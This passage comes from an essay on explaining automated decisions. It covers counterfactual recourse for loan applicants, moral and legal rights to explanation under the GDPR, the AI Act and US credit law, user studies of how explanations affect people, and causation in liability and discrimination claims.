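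One reply is that advice given without a causal graph still makes causal assumptions. Karimi and colleagues show that counterfactual advice is guaranteed to work if no feature affects any other. A lender who sends such advice is in effect relying on a graph with no links between features, which is usually among the least plausible graphs.

Another approach is to find advice that works under every plausible graph. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which nobody can tell from the data whether a mortgage applicant's savings reduce her debt or her debt prevents her from saving. The easiest action under each graph fails under the other, but setting both savings and debt to suitable values works under either and takes only slightly more effort. Similarly, our loan applicant would score 70 with an income of 35 and savings of 17.5,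 whatever the relationship between the two. If raising her income also raises her savings, she reaches the savings figure without extra effort.

Advice that succeeds under every possible causal graph becomes harder to find as the number of graphs grows. In a simulation with 20 variables, Li and colleagues found such advice for 341 of 1,000 people, and it worked for 251 of them (74%). When they required success under only some of the graphs, they could advise 436 people, but the advice worked for only 184 (42%). Advice counted as working if the model changed its decision, whether or not the person became more likely to repay.

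Plečko and colleagues show how lenders can also learn from records of the same people before and after they acted. The records show how far unobserved circumstances carry over and whether the statistical model fits, but they cover only people the lender refused. The method still needs a causal graph, though it doesn't need the equations in advance.

The objection holds against precise individual forecasts, such as "raising your income by 5 will be enough". It is much weaker against a basic distinction between causes and symptoms. A bank doesn't need a complete causal graph to know that a temporary gift from a relative won't help someone keep up with repayments.

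### What a lender can honestly promise

A bank is safest promising to approve an application with stated figures, rather than promising that a particular action will lead to approval. Our bank can tell the applicant, "If you reapply within 12 months with a verified income of at least 35 and savings of at least 17.5, and nothing else has changed, we will approve the loan." The bank can check this against its own model without a causal graph, because the promise specifies both figures and leaves it to her how to reach them. It can say "at least" because the model's score always rises with income and savings. A bank whose model lacks this property would have to test the whole range of figures the promise covers.

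The bank must honour the promise even if it refits the model in the meantime. That risk is reasonable here because people who meet the condition can repay, but it would be a bad one for a promise based on savings alone. The bank should still tell her that her savings counted against her, because that is part of why it refused her, but it shouldn't present a larger balance as a way to qualify.

Any statement about what her actions will achieve should be a forecast. If the bank has followed enough borrowers to know, it might add, "Most people whose income rises to 35 reach this level of savings within a year", but it can't promise that she will be one of them.

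If no change an applicant could feasibly make would reverse the bank's refusal, the bank should tell her so and not give her a list of things to work on. Cheon and colleagues suggest also notifying the model's developers or a regulator in such cases, because only a change to the model could help her.

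## What a causal explanation does for justification

Recourse is for an applicant who accepts the bank's decision and wants a different one next time. Another applicant may think the decision was wrong and ask the bank to justify it. A causal explanation gives the reason the bank refused her, while a justification gives a reason that makes the refusal right. Because people call both "reasons", it is easy to mistake one for the other.

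Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, the considerations someone acted on, from normative reasons, the considerations that really count in favour of an action. Some causes are neither. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) gives the example of Aruna, who fails to collect a friend from the airport because she is ill. Her illness explains the failure, but she didn't weigh it up and act on it. The arithmetic inside a network explains its output in much the same way.

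### Four combinations

Suppose a bank uses the familiar score, income + 2 × savings, but subtracts 15 for applicants of one nationality. Nationality has no bearing on whether applicants repay. An applicant of that nationality earns 40 and has savings of 20. She would repay, but the bank refuses her because her score is 80 − 15 = 65 and she needs 70. The table compares her case with two others. In the table, a refusal counts as justified if the bank had good evidence that the applicant would default.

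| Explanation | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Justified | Our first applicant, who earns 30 and would default, learns that she scored 60 and needed 70 |
| Accurate | Unjustified | The applicant who earns 40 learns that she would have scored 80 with a different nationality |
| Inaccurate | Unjustified, but looks justified | The bank tells her that it refuses everyone who earns less than 45, although it has no such rule |
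| None available | Justified | A hospital orders more tests because a network flagged a scan. In trials the network made fewer errors than doctors, but nobody knows what it responded to |

Even in the first row, the explanation doesn't justify the refusal by itself, because a badly designed score could have caused the same refusal. The justification also needs the fact that people with such scores tend to default, and the norm that a bank may refuse people who are likely to default. In the second row, the explanation reveals a wrong only because we already accept a norm against penalising nationality. A causal explanation therefore supplies only one premise of an argument about justification.

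### A right to explanation

Vredenburgh argues that people have a moral right to explanations from powerful institutions that they can't realistically avoid. (The next section covers rights to explanation in law.) On her account, a right has to protect an important and widely shared interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and do so at a tolerable cost. The interest here is what she calls informed self-advocacy, which consists of three abilities:

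- having a say in what the rules are;
- planning one's conduct so as to meet them;
- holding decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness.

Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that evidence of wrongdoing isn't enough for accountability. Behm applied for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every employer used a personality test, and every one rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. But most people who learned that they had scored "red" wouldn't know what the score was supposed to measure or whether it predicted job performance well, so they couldn't tell that they had grounds for complaint.

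Vredenburgh concludes that decision-makers owe people the rule they applied and the main reasons for it. So that people can plan, she also wants them to know what generally leads to outcomes such as repaying a loan, "not the causal history of a particular decision". She distinguishes this information from the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed. These causal claims are world-level, so the best-known moral argument for a right to explanation doesn't require most of the explanation methods described so far.

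Doshi-Velez and Kortz (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, come closer to asking for model-level claims. They say an explanation should let an observer determine how much a particular input influenced the output. It might give the main factors in a decision, whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, or why two similar cases came out differently. They also think society demands an explanation only when the decision affected someone other than the decision-maker, knowing about an error would be useful, and there is some reason to suspect one.

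How much detail people need depends on the kind of error. Vredenburgh describes an Australian government program that looked for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year's fortnights. Someone who earned 26,000 over 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13 would appear to have earned 1,000 in each of the 26. The program could then demand money back for fortnights in which she had no income. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could challenge these demands without knowing how the program had handled their own cases. This worked because the faulty rule could be stated in one sentence, which is rarely possible with a neural network.

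For complex models, Vredenburgh would accept a simplified description and experts who help people use it for free. But she says that false explanations are useless or harmful, because people act on them and fail. When the stakes are high and a system distributes harms, she would rule out procedures that are too opaque for people to learn how to comply with them.

Cordasco and Véliz (2026) doubt that self-advocacy can support a general right to explanation. An explanation that is useful for self-advocacy has to be reliable and open to independent checks. They argue that these demands reduce the quality of decisions in open-ended settings, where decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go. Hiring for a job that nobody has done before might be an example. They think people are still sometimes owed a full explanation, but on grounds of legality, fairness or trust. The objection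 seems weaker for ordinary lending, where the bank already knows it is trying to predict repayment.

### Justification by norms and results

Others think that a model can be justified without any causal explanation. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) argues that an effective explanation would have to give motivating reasons, which explanation algorithms can't provide, whereas a justification needs only normative reasons. It concludes that people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) reviews several such arguments. Alex London points out that doctors have often used treatments without knowing why they worked, and that insisting on explainable but less accurate systems could leave diseases undiagnosed. Maya Krishnan argues that even discrimination can be detected without an explanation, from the distribution of outcomes.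 Buijsman also cites Loi and colleagues (2021) for the view that simpler forms of transparency could serve legitimacy and self-advocacy.

*Explanation and the Right to Explanation* reaches a similar position from the philosophy of explanation. It argues that the explanations people want for moral reasons are hard or impossible to get from automated systems, and recommends judging these systems by their outcomes.

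Buijsman replies that a model's accuracy can differ from the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. In one study he cites, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with help from a system that was right 86% of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when it differed from the system's. In another, 181 recruiters did worse with a system that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they made less effort.

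These are good reasons to test the whole arrangement of people and software. They don't show that explanations would improve it, and Buijsman accepts that current explanations fall short of what he wants from them. He proposes giving opaque systems a supporting role, so that a person makes the final decision and can explain it without referring to the system's output.

### What it takes to contest one decision

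Good norms and good test results can justify a bank's use of a model in general, but they can't show that a particular decision was free of error. Suppose an applicant earns 40 and has savings of 20, but a clerk enters her savings as 2. Her score is 40 + 2 × 2 = 44 instead of 80, and the bank refuses her. The bank's lending policy and excellent repayment figures wouldn't help her find the mistake. She needs to know which figures the model used and that the wrong one caused the refusal.

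The theory behind the results-based view is compatible with this point. Buijsman traces that view to John Rawls's idea that a procedure is just if it leads to the right outcome often enough, and that an individual decision is justified if it comes from consistently applying such a procedure. Checking whether the bank applied its procedure consistently in this case requires finding out what produced the decision, but not necessarily how the network works internally. For the typing error, a copy of the inputs and one rerun with the correct figure would be enough.

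Being able to contest a decision may also matter for reasons other than correcting errors. According to *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, theories of procedural justice also value contestation because it respects people's dignity, whether as rational agents or as members of a community. A litigant with a hopeless appeal still gets a hearing, and on this view a court could owe her an accurate account of its decision even though she has no chance of changing it.

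### How explanations affect the people who receive them

Explanations can change what people believe and do, whether or not the explanations are accurate. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested whether explanations of a model lead people to draw conclusions about the world. In two online experiments, they asked a total of 364 people to advise a friend who wanted a higher salary. The advice concerned nine factors, including an advanced degree, an office plant and a penthouse apartment.

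The first experiment had 93 participants in three groups. The control group heard nothing about AI. The second group learned that an AI system used these factors and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The third group also received a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example, that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they expected people with each factor to earn more, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire it to raise his salary.

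People who received explanations gave stronger recommendations than either of the other groups (p < 0.001 for each). Their expectations about who earns more did not differ significantly from those of people who saw only the prediction. The explanations therefore seem to have changed beliefs about what causes a higher salary, not just about what goes along with one. The effect was small (η² = 0.03, so the groups accounted for about 3% of the variation in answers). There was no effect for education or for working in the public or private sector, perhaps because people already thought that these affect pay.

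The second experiment, with 271 participants, repeated the three conditions with and without a warning. For those who received explanations, the warning said that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations described these correlations, not what causes higher salaries. The warning lowered their recommendations (p = 0.01) to about the level of people who had seen only the prediction, but they were still higher than the control group's. Hearing that an AI system used a factor therefore still seemed to make people recommend it more. Tešić and Hahn give no effect size for the warning.

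The wording of an explanation can also affect whether people accept a recommendation. *Imaginative Thought*, a review of research on how people imagine alternatives, describes experiments in which an AI system recommended a different option from the one a participant had chosen. When the system added that past outcomes would have been worse under the participant's choice, between a third and nearly half of participants switched. Saying that past outcomes were good because of the recommended option didn't seem to have this effect.

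Explanations may also make people less willing to challenge a decision. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some were told how the AI worked, some were told how it had reached its recommendation, and some received no explanation. The table gives the average ratings on a seven-point scale, as reported in UCD Smurfit School's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*.

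| Rating | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

Feeling treated with respect accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. The researchers suggest that explanations can strengthen the perceived legitimacy of such decisions. But participants were imagining a case, and real litigants with something to lose may react differently. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations, found no study of how people were affected when their own cases went through an AI-assisted process in the UK justice system.

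None of these effects depended on the explanation being valid. Tešić and Hahn made up the list of factors and used the same formula to explain each one, and these explanations still influenced people's advice. The participants in the court study had no way to check what they were told about the AI. Greater trust is therefore not evidence that an explanation is accurate.

Fewer appeals aren't necessarily an improvement either. Suppose a court rules against 100 people, and 20 of the rulings are wrong. Without explanations, 60% of people appeal, including 12 of the 20 with good grounds. If a reassuring explanation lowers the rate to 45% for everyone, there are 12 fewer pointless appeals, but also three more wrong rulings that nobody challenges. A useful explanation would discourage appeals against correct rulings and encourage them against wrong ones. To test for this, researchers would have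 to vary both whether the ruling was right and whether people received an explanation.

### Explanations from an interested party

A bank that wants to avoid complaints has a reason to prefer reassuring explanations. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish this situation from cooperative ones, such as when engineers look for faults in their own model. They argue that explanations produced after a decision can't serve their legal purpose when the explainer and the recipient have opposing interests, because the explainer chooses among many available explanations.

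The loan example showed that the choice of distance measure, attribution method or baseline can change an explanation. Experiments on a credit dataset with 20 features produced more than 100 counterfactual explanations to choose from for each person. The choice of model can also change an explanation. Two models agreed on 94% of their predictions about diabetes, but their attributions could differ even when their predictions were the same.

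An explainer can mislead by choosing which true explanation to give. The applicant who scored 65 because of her nationality would have reached 70 with an income of 45 or with savings of 22.5. The bank can tell her either of these facts and leave out her nationality. The explanation would pass any test of whether it is true of the model, but it would make an unjustified refusal look like an ordinary one.

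Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations are redundant for an outside examiner who has access to the model. If she can submit applications and see the results, she can check whether the explanations are consistent with the model's decisions, but she could also ignore the explanations and test the model for discrimination directly. With the source code and training data as well, she could retrain the model or generate other explanations, but she still couldn't establish which explanation was correct.

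Bordt and colleagues' argument is convincing for explanations that the bank selects, but it goes too far in suggesting that no explanation is more correct than another. As with Shapley values, a question about one specific change still has a definite answer. If the examiner changes only the nationality field, the applicant's score rises from 65 to 80, whatever attribution method or distance measure the bank prefers. This result is itself a counterfactual explanation. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods, and say the important difference is who designs them. They therefore object mainly to letting the interested party choose the question.

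Independent testing could take that choice away from the bank under some conditions. The examiner has to know that she is testing the model the bank uses, which she can check by rerunning a random sample of past applications and comparing the decisions. Running the model is not enough if the bank has replaced nationality with a substitute, such as the language of the application form, because changing the nationality field would then have no effect. She would also have to compare outcomes for real applicants and find out whether the substitute helps to predict repayment. Fixing the explanation method in advance would help too, but the bank could still choose the model with the most convenient explanations from several equally accurate ones.

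Testing doesn't settle what counts as a good reason for refusing someone. It also does little for an applicant who can't commission tests herself. Vredenburgh's free experts could give her some help, because they see many people's cases and can notice patterns that no single applicant could. An adviser who had seen the same bank refuse several well-paid applicants of one nationality would know to ask the examiner to change the nationality field.

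## Explanation and causation in law

An applicant refused by a bank can rarely test the bank's model herself, so what she learns about the refusal depends largely on what the law requires the bank to tell her. When someone sues over an injury or financial loss involving an automated system, the court also has to decide whether the system caused it. Explaining a refusal mostly requires a model-level claim, while showing that a system caused a loss requires a world-level claim as well.

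### The right to an explanation in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. Article 22 allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this included an explanation of the individual decision.

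In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that it does. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her as a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. Its explanation didn't fit the decision, because the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good.

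The CJEU ruled that she could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The system's complexity does not excuse giving no explanation. But a national court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the agency's real assessment differed from the one it had described to her, it also had to explain the difference.

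This requires a model-level claim. The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible reason that the bank didn't use, such as the previous section's invented rule about incomes below 45. The agency doesn't have to identify the internal parts of its system or show that anything in her record causes people to default.

The customer may still be unable to tell whether the explanation is true. A court-appointed expert in Vienna had recommended giving her the formula and a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check hers against them. The CJEU did not adopt that recommendation. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the customer may see. Member states can't make a blanket rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.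 The court or authority is therefore best placed to test the explanation in a disputed case.

### Whether an attribution would be enough

The judgment doesn't mention SHAP or any other explanation method. The table applies the judgment's standard to four things the bank could send our first applicant, who has an income of 30 and savings of 15.

| Explanation | How well it fits the standard |
|---|---|
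| Conditional Shapley values | Poorly, because they can give credit to data the model never used |
| Marginal Shapley values: income −10, savings −10 | Partly. They don't credit unused data, but they don't tell her which figures would have led to approval |
| "With savings of 20 on your form and the same income, we would have approved you" | Better, because it is true of the model and gives a specific change, but it leaves out how income counted |
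| "We add your income to twice your savings and approve scores of 70 or more" | Well, because this formula is short enough to understand |

An attribution can help a bank find the inputs worth mentioning, but it is a weak explanation by itself. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), is clearer on this than the judgment. It says people must be able to understand which of their data the system used "and how they have been used". The press release isn't binding, but a list of attribution scores would rarely meet that standard.

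A single counterfactual can also be inadequate. If the bank that penalised one nationality mentions only an applicant's savings, it omits a principle it actually applied. A sensible reading of the judgment is that counterfactuals are acceptable only if they cover the data that made a substantial difference.

### The Dutch authority's draft guidance

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published draft guidance on these duties in April 2026. A summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), describes two forms of explanation. Organisations should give a general explanation without being asked, usually before the decision, covering the categories of data and the overall weight of each factor. On request, they should also give a specific explanation of the person's own decision, covering the data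 used, the weight of each factor in that case, any intermediate scores, and how the data relate to the outcome.

An explanation of how a model treats all applicants and an explanation of one applicant's result can't replace each other, because they make claims about different populations. "Savings count double" is true for all our bank's applicants, but a particular applicant can't learn from it whether 5 more in savings would have changed her result.

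The draft also includes a Finnish case that shows how useful a specific explanation can be. According to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026), a man who was refused a loan asked for an explanation and learned that he would have received it if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. This didn't tell him how to get a loan, but it gave him grounds to complain.

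The authority doubts that current techniques are good enough. It accepts SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations as aids, but cites a study that found no available technique complete enough for a person to check the decision. It knows of no sufficient technique for what it calls opaque models, which have many inputs and respond to them non-linearly and in inconsistent directions. PPC Land reports that the authority wants organisations to establish whether they can meet their duties before they deploy such a model.

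That is good advice, but the claim about opaque models seems too strong for specific explanations. A bank can rerun even the most complex model with one applicant's income changed, and the CJEU accepted that this kind of information could be enough. A general explanation is harder, since nobody can state in a few sentences how such a model treats everyone.

The authority also rejects asking a large language model to explain itself. Its example is a model that answers "3" when asked for the square root of 9 and explains that 3 times 3 is 9. The explanation justifies the answer but doesn't describe how the system produced it. This is the right default for a legal duty, because a model's stated reasons can omit something that influenced its answer. But the authority also relies on a 2024 paper's conclusion that language models can't explain themselves, which goes further than newer evidence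 supports. Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations help people predict their decisions. A bank could use such an explanation as a first guess and then test it by changing the input.

The consultation closed on 26 May 2026. In *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, from the programme of that month's CPDP privacy conference, the authority said it would publish the guidance later in the year. The text still appears to be a draft, and even a final version would show how the authority interprets the law but would not bind the courts.

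The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, also gives people a right to a clear and comprehensible explanation of a lender's automated credit assessment.

### Whether a human made the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so companies often argue that a person was involved. Whether that person affected the decision is a causal question.

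In the largest case so far, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 over automatic suspensions of drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's system temporarily deactivated accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. This happened between 2018 and 2022, and 171 French drivers complained. The authority found that Uber had made unlawful automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them.

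Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final judgment. In Sterling's Reuters article, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company strongly disagrees and points to human reviews in its policies. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* warns that nominal review, or routine approval of the system's recommendations, is unlikely to be enough.

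Records alone may not show whether human review affects a decision. Suppose a company's reviewers confirm all 1,000 suspensions that its system proposes. They may be approving everything without looking, or the system may have been right every time. An auditor could distinguish the two by adding 50 cases in which the system is known to be wrong. If the reviewers also confirm those, human review has no effect on the outcome.

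The EU's AI Act avoids part of this problem. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a significant decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, even if a person makes the final choice. High-risk uses include credit scoring. The organisation must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

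It is less clear when Article 86 applies. The Act's general start date was originally 2 August 2026. Since the 2026 amendments, according to National Law Review, the requirements for high-risk systems on this list apply only from 2 December 2027. The European Commission's proposal for the delay covered the sections that define high-risk systems and set requirements for them. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which suggests that its original date still stands. But a company could argue that no system is legally high-risk until the definition applies, so someone who relies on Article 86 before December 2027 should also use the GDPR where it applies.

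### Principal reasons in American credit law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, whether a person or a program made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must give the principal reasons, and telling an applicant that her score was too low isn't enough. The official commentary requires the reasons to match the factors the lender actually scored, and suggests that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

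This is a model-level duty like the European one, but less demanding. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Income" could be a sufficient reason, even if the lender doesn't state what income would have been enough.

Under the commentary, a lender can choose the reasons in two ways. It can list the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. The two methods can give different reasons. Suppose an applicant to our bank has an income of 32 and savings of 14, so she gets 32 points for income and 28 for savings.

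| Comparison group | Average points for income | Average points for savings | Her largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 40 | 40 | Savings (12 points) |
| Applicants who only just passed | 40 | 30 | Income (8 points) |

The bank could list both factors if there were only two, but with 20, the choice of comparison group can determine which reasons the applicant sees. For a score that adds up separate points for each factor, the first method gives the marginal Shapley values. American law therefore already accepts something close to an attribution, at least for simple scores.

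Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results, but a neural network doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so it's unclear what the results should be similar to. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the view that lenders must give accurate reasons however complex their models are, and that those who use post-hoc explanations must be able to validate them. A circular has less legal weight than the regulation, and the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so anyone citing the circular should check its status. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B. The changes to Regulation B that the bureau proposed in November 2025 didn't address that duty and mainly concerned discrimination.

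### Other rules on automated decisions

Several newer laws use different words for how much the system must have contributed before any duty arises.

| Law | Start | Required link between system and decision | What the person can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's privacy regulations | 1 January 2027 for existing uses | The technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | The system's logic, its output and how the business used that output |
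| Colorado's SB 26-189 | January 2027 | The technology materially influences the decision | After an adverse decision, the role the technology played |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Already in force | No meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, with a right to contest it and obtain human review |
| Australia's Privacy Act amendments | 10 December 2026 | The program is substantially and directly related to the decision | A general description in the privacy policy |

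California's regulations will affect fewer bank loans than one might expect, because the state's privacy law exempts personal data that a federal financial privacy act already covers.

UK law has diverged from EU law on when companies may automate decisions. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains that a company can now rely on its legitimate interests, provided it informs people and lets them contest the result. Mills & Reeve doesn't think the change would have made Uber's process legal. British courts may take the CJEU's 2025 judgment into account but don't have to follow it. The UK's data protection regulator consulted on new guidance from March to May 2026 (ICO, 2026).

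In Australia, a program can be substantially related to a decision if it is a key factor in a human's choice, according to Holding Redlich's *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026). Showing this is easier than showing that the decision would have been different without the program. But the resulting duty concerns a company's privacy policy, so people won't learn from it why a particular application failed.

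### Proving that a system caused harm

When someone claims compensation, courts usually start by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's wrongful act. This is called the but-for test. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital*, an English case from 1969, a hospital doctor failed to examine a man who had swallowed arsenic. The doctor was negligent, but the man's widow lost because he would have died even with proper care.

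For an automated system, the test usually involves two causal links. Suppose a hospital's program ranks patients by urgency. A programming fault makes it treat a missing oxygen reading as normal and rank a patient last. She waits six hours and suffers permanent damage. Her lawyers have to show that the fault caused the low ranking and that the delay caused the damage.

Experts can test the first link by correcting the fault and rerunning the program on her record. If she then comes first, the fault made the difference. The second link concerns her body, so no experiment on the program can establish it.

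Suppose a good medical trial shows that 80 of 100 patients recover if doctors treat them at once, but only 40 of 100 recover after a six-hour delay. Of the 60 who don't recover after a delay, no more than 20 would have failed to recover with prompt treatment. The delay therefore harmed at least 40 of the 60, or 67%. This could be enough in an English civil court, where the claimant must show that her case is more likely than not to be true.

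If only 65 of 100 patients recovered with prompt treatment, the minimum would be 25 of 60, or 42%. The true share could be higher, because the trial doesn't show whether prompt treatment harms some patients while helping others. If prompt treatment harms no one, the true share is exactly 42%, and she would lose unless she had other evidence about her own case.

The but-for test also has trouble with overdetermination. Suppose a nurse had independently ranked the same patient last, and either ranking was enough to make the patient wait. The patient would still have waited without the program's fault or without the nurse's mistake, so neither counts as a cause under the test. Courts don't always accept this result. In *FCA v Arch* (2021), an insurance case, the UK Supreme Court imagined 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff when fewer would have been enough. It thought each of them could still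 count as a cause. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* also treats each of several acts as a cause when any one of them would have been enough.

Experts who test a program with two faults should allow for this by correcting both together as well as one at a time.

### Presumptions in the Product Liability Directive

Injured people often can't get the evidence they need for such tests. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes this easier in some cases. It covers products, including software such as AI systems, that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. The claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence.

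If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. Courts must also presume certain facts unless the manufacturer rebuts them:

- A court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent such harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- It presumes the causal link if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.
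- It can presume the defect, the link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what she alleges is likely.

The recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, give having to explain an AI system's inner workings as an example of such difficulty. The patient's lawyers might therefore succeed without showing how the program reached its ranking. The manufacturer could still respond by rerunning the program with the fault corrected. If the patient came last again, that would be good evidence that the fault made no difference.

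A presumption determines who loses when the evidence doesn't settle the question. It doesn't make an explanation of the model more accurate, and a successful claim doesn't prove that anyone has found the mechanism.

The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, unless the property or data is used only for work. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination on their own, so our loan applicant couldn't use it to claim for a wrongful refusal.

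The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have helped with some of these other claims. It would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had influenced an AI system's output, but the claimant would still have had to show that the output caused the damage. Claims outside the Product Liability Directive now depend largely on national law and on other EU rules, such as the right to compensation under the GDPR.

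### Whether an automated system relied on a statement

Sometimes the organisation that runs an automated process is the claimant. In *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners*, the Danish tax authority sued for about £1.4 billion in the High Court in London, alleging that traders had used false statements to obtain refunds of dividend tax. To win a claim for deceit, it had to show that it had relied on those statements when it paid.

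The trial judge rejected the claim in October 2025. SKAT had paid the refunds through a nearly automatic process with very few checks, and it couldn't show that the alleged false statements had induced the payments. The fact that it paid after receiving the applications wasn't enough to prove reliance.

The older law on reliance assumes a human reader. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), an investor acted partly on a false statement in a prospectus and partly on his own mistaken belief. He won because the false statement only had to be one of the things actively present to his mind. A program has no mind in this sense, so a court has to consider what its designers intended and what the program did with the statement.

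Suppose someone with savings of 20 tells our bank that she earns 40 when she actually earns 30. Her score is 80, and the bank lends to her. With her true income, her score would have been 70 and the bank would still have approved the loan, so the false figure affected the score but not the decision. If the form also contained a declaration that the program never read, changing the declaration would affect neither. The bank can establish these facts by rerunning the model, but a court has to decide whether an effect on the score alone amounts to reliance.

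### Discrimination without a known cause

Proving indirect discrimination can take less causal knowledge than estimating gender's total effect. In the earlier CV example, a model penalised career gaps and accepted 60% of women and 76% of men. Under EU equality law, a neutral rule that puts women at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer can justify it. The claimant doesn't have to prove why women have more gaps.

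In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a promotion test that older candidates and those from ethnic minorities had passed less often than others, and nobody knew why. The court held that the claimants had to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage and that they had suffered this disadvantage themselves, but didn't have to explain the difference in pass rates.

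The women's claim therefore wouldn't fail at this stage just because a recruitment scheme might explain the career gaps. The employer could defend the rule, for example with evidence that people with recent experience do the job better, which is a claim about the world. It could also run one woman's CV through the model again without the gap. If the model still rejected her, the rule probably hadn't caused her rejection.

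### What evidence from a model can prove

The most useful experiment in court is usually to rerun the system with one thing changed. This requires the exact version of the model, the original input, and any settings or rules applied to the output that affected the decision. If the output is partly random, the operator must also have saved the random choices. Otherwise, repeated runs can only estimate how likely each output was. An updated model may behave differently, so lawyers should ask the operator to preserve the old one as soon as a dispute begins.

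| Evidence | What it can help to prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun with one input or fault corrected | Whether this output would have been different | Whether the harm would have happened anyway |
| Feature attribution | Which inputs deserve a direct test | What a specific change would have done |
| Patching of internal components | That a component affected the output in the tested runs | Whether the output also had another route, and whether anyone was at fault |
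| The model's written explanation | What the user was told | Whether the stated reason influenced the output |
| Trial of outcomes with and without the system | Its average effect on people | Whether it harmed this claimant |

Each side will tend to choose experiments that favour it. A manufacturer might correct only one of two faults, and a claimant might compare her case with an unrealistic input. A court could limit this by having both sides' experts agree on the changes to test before either side runs the model.
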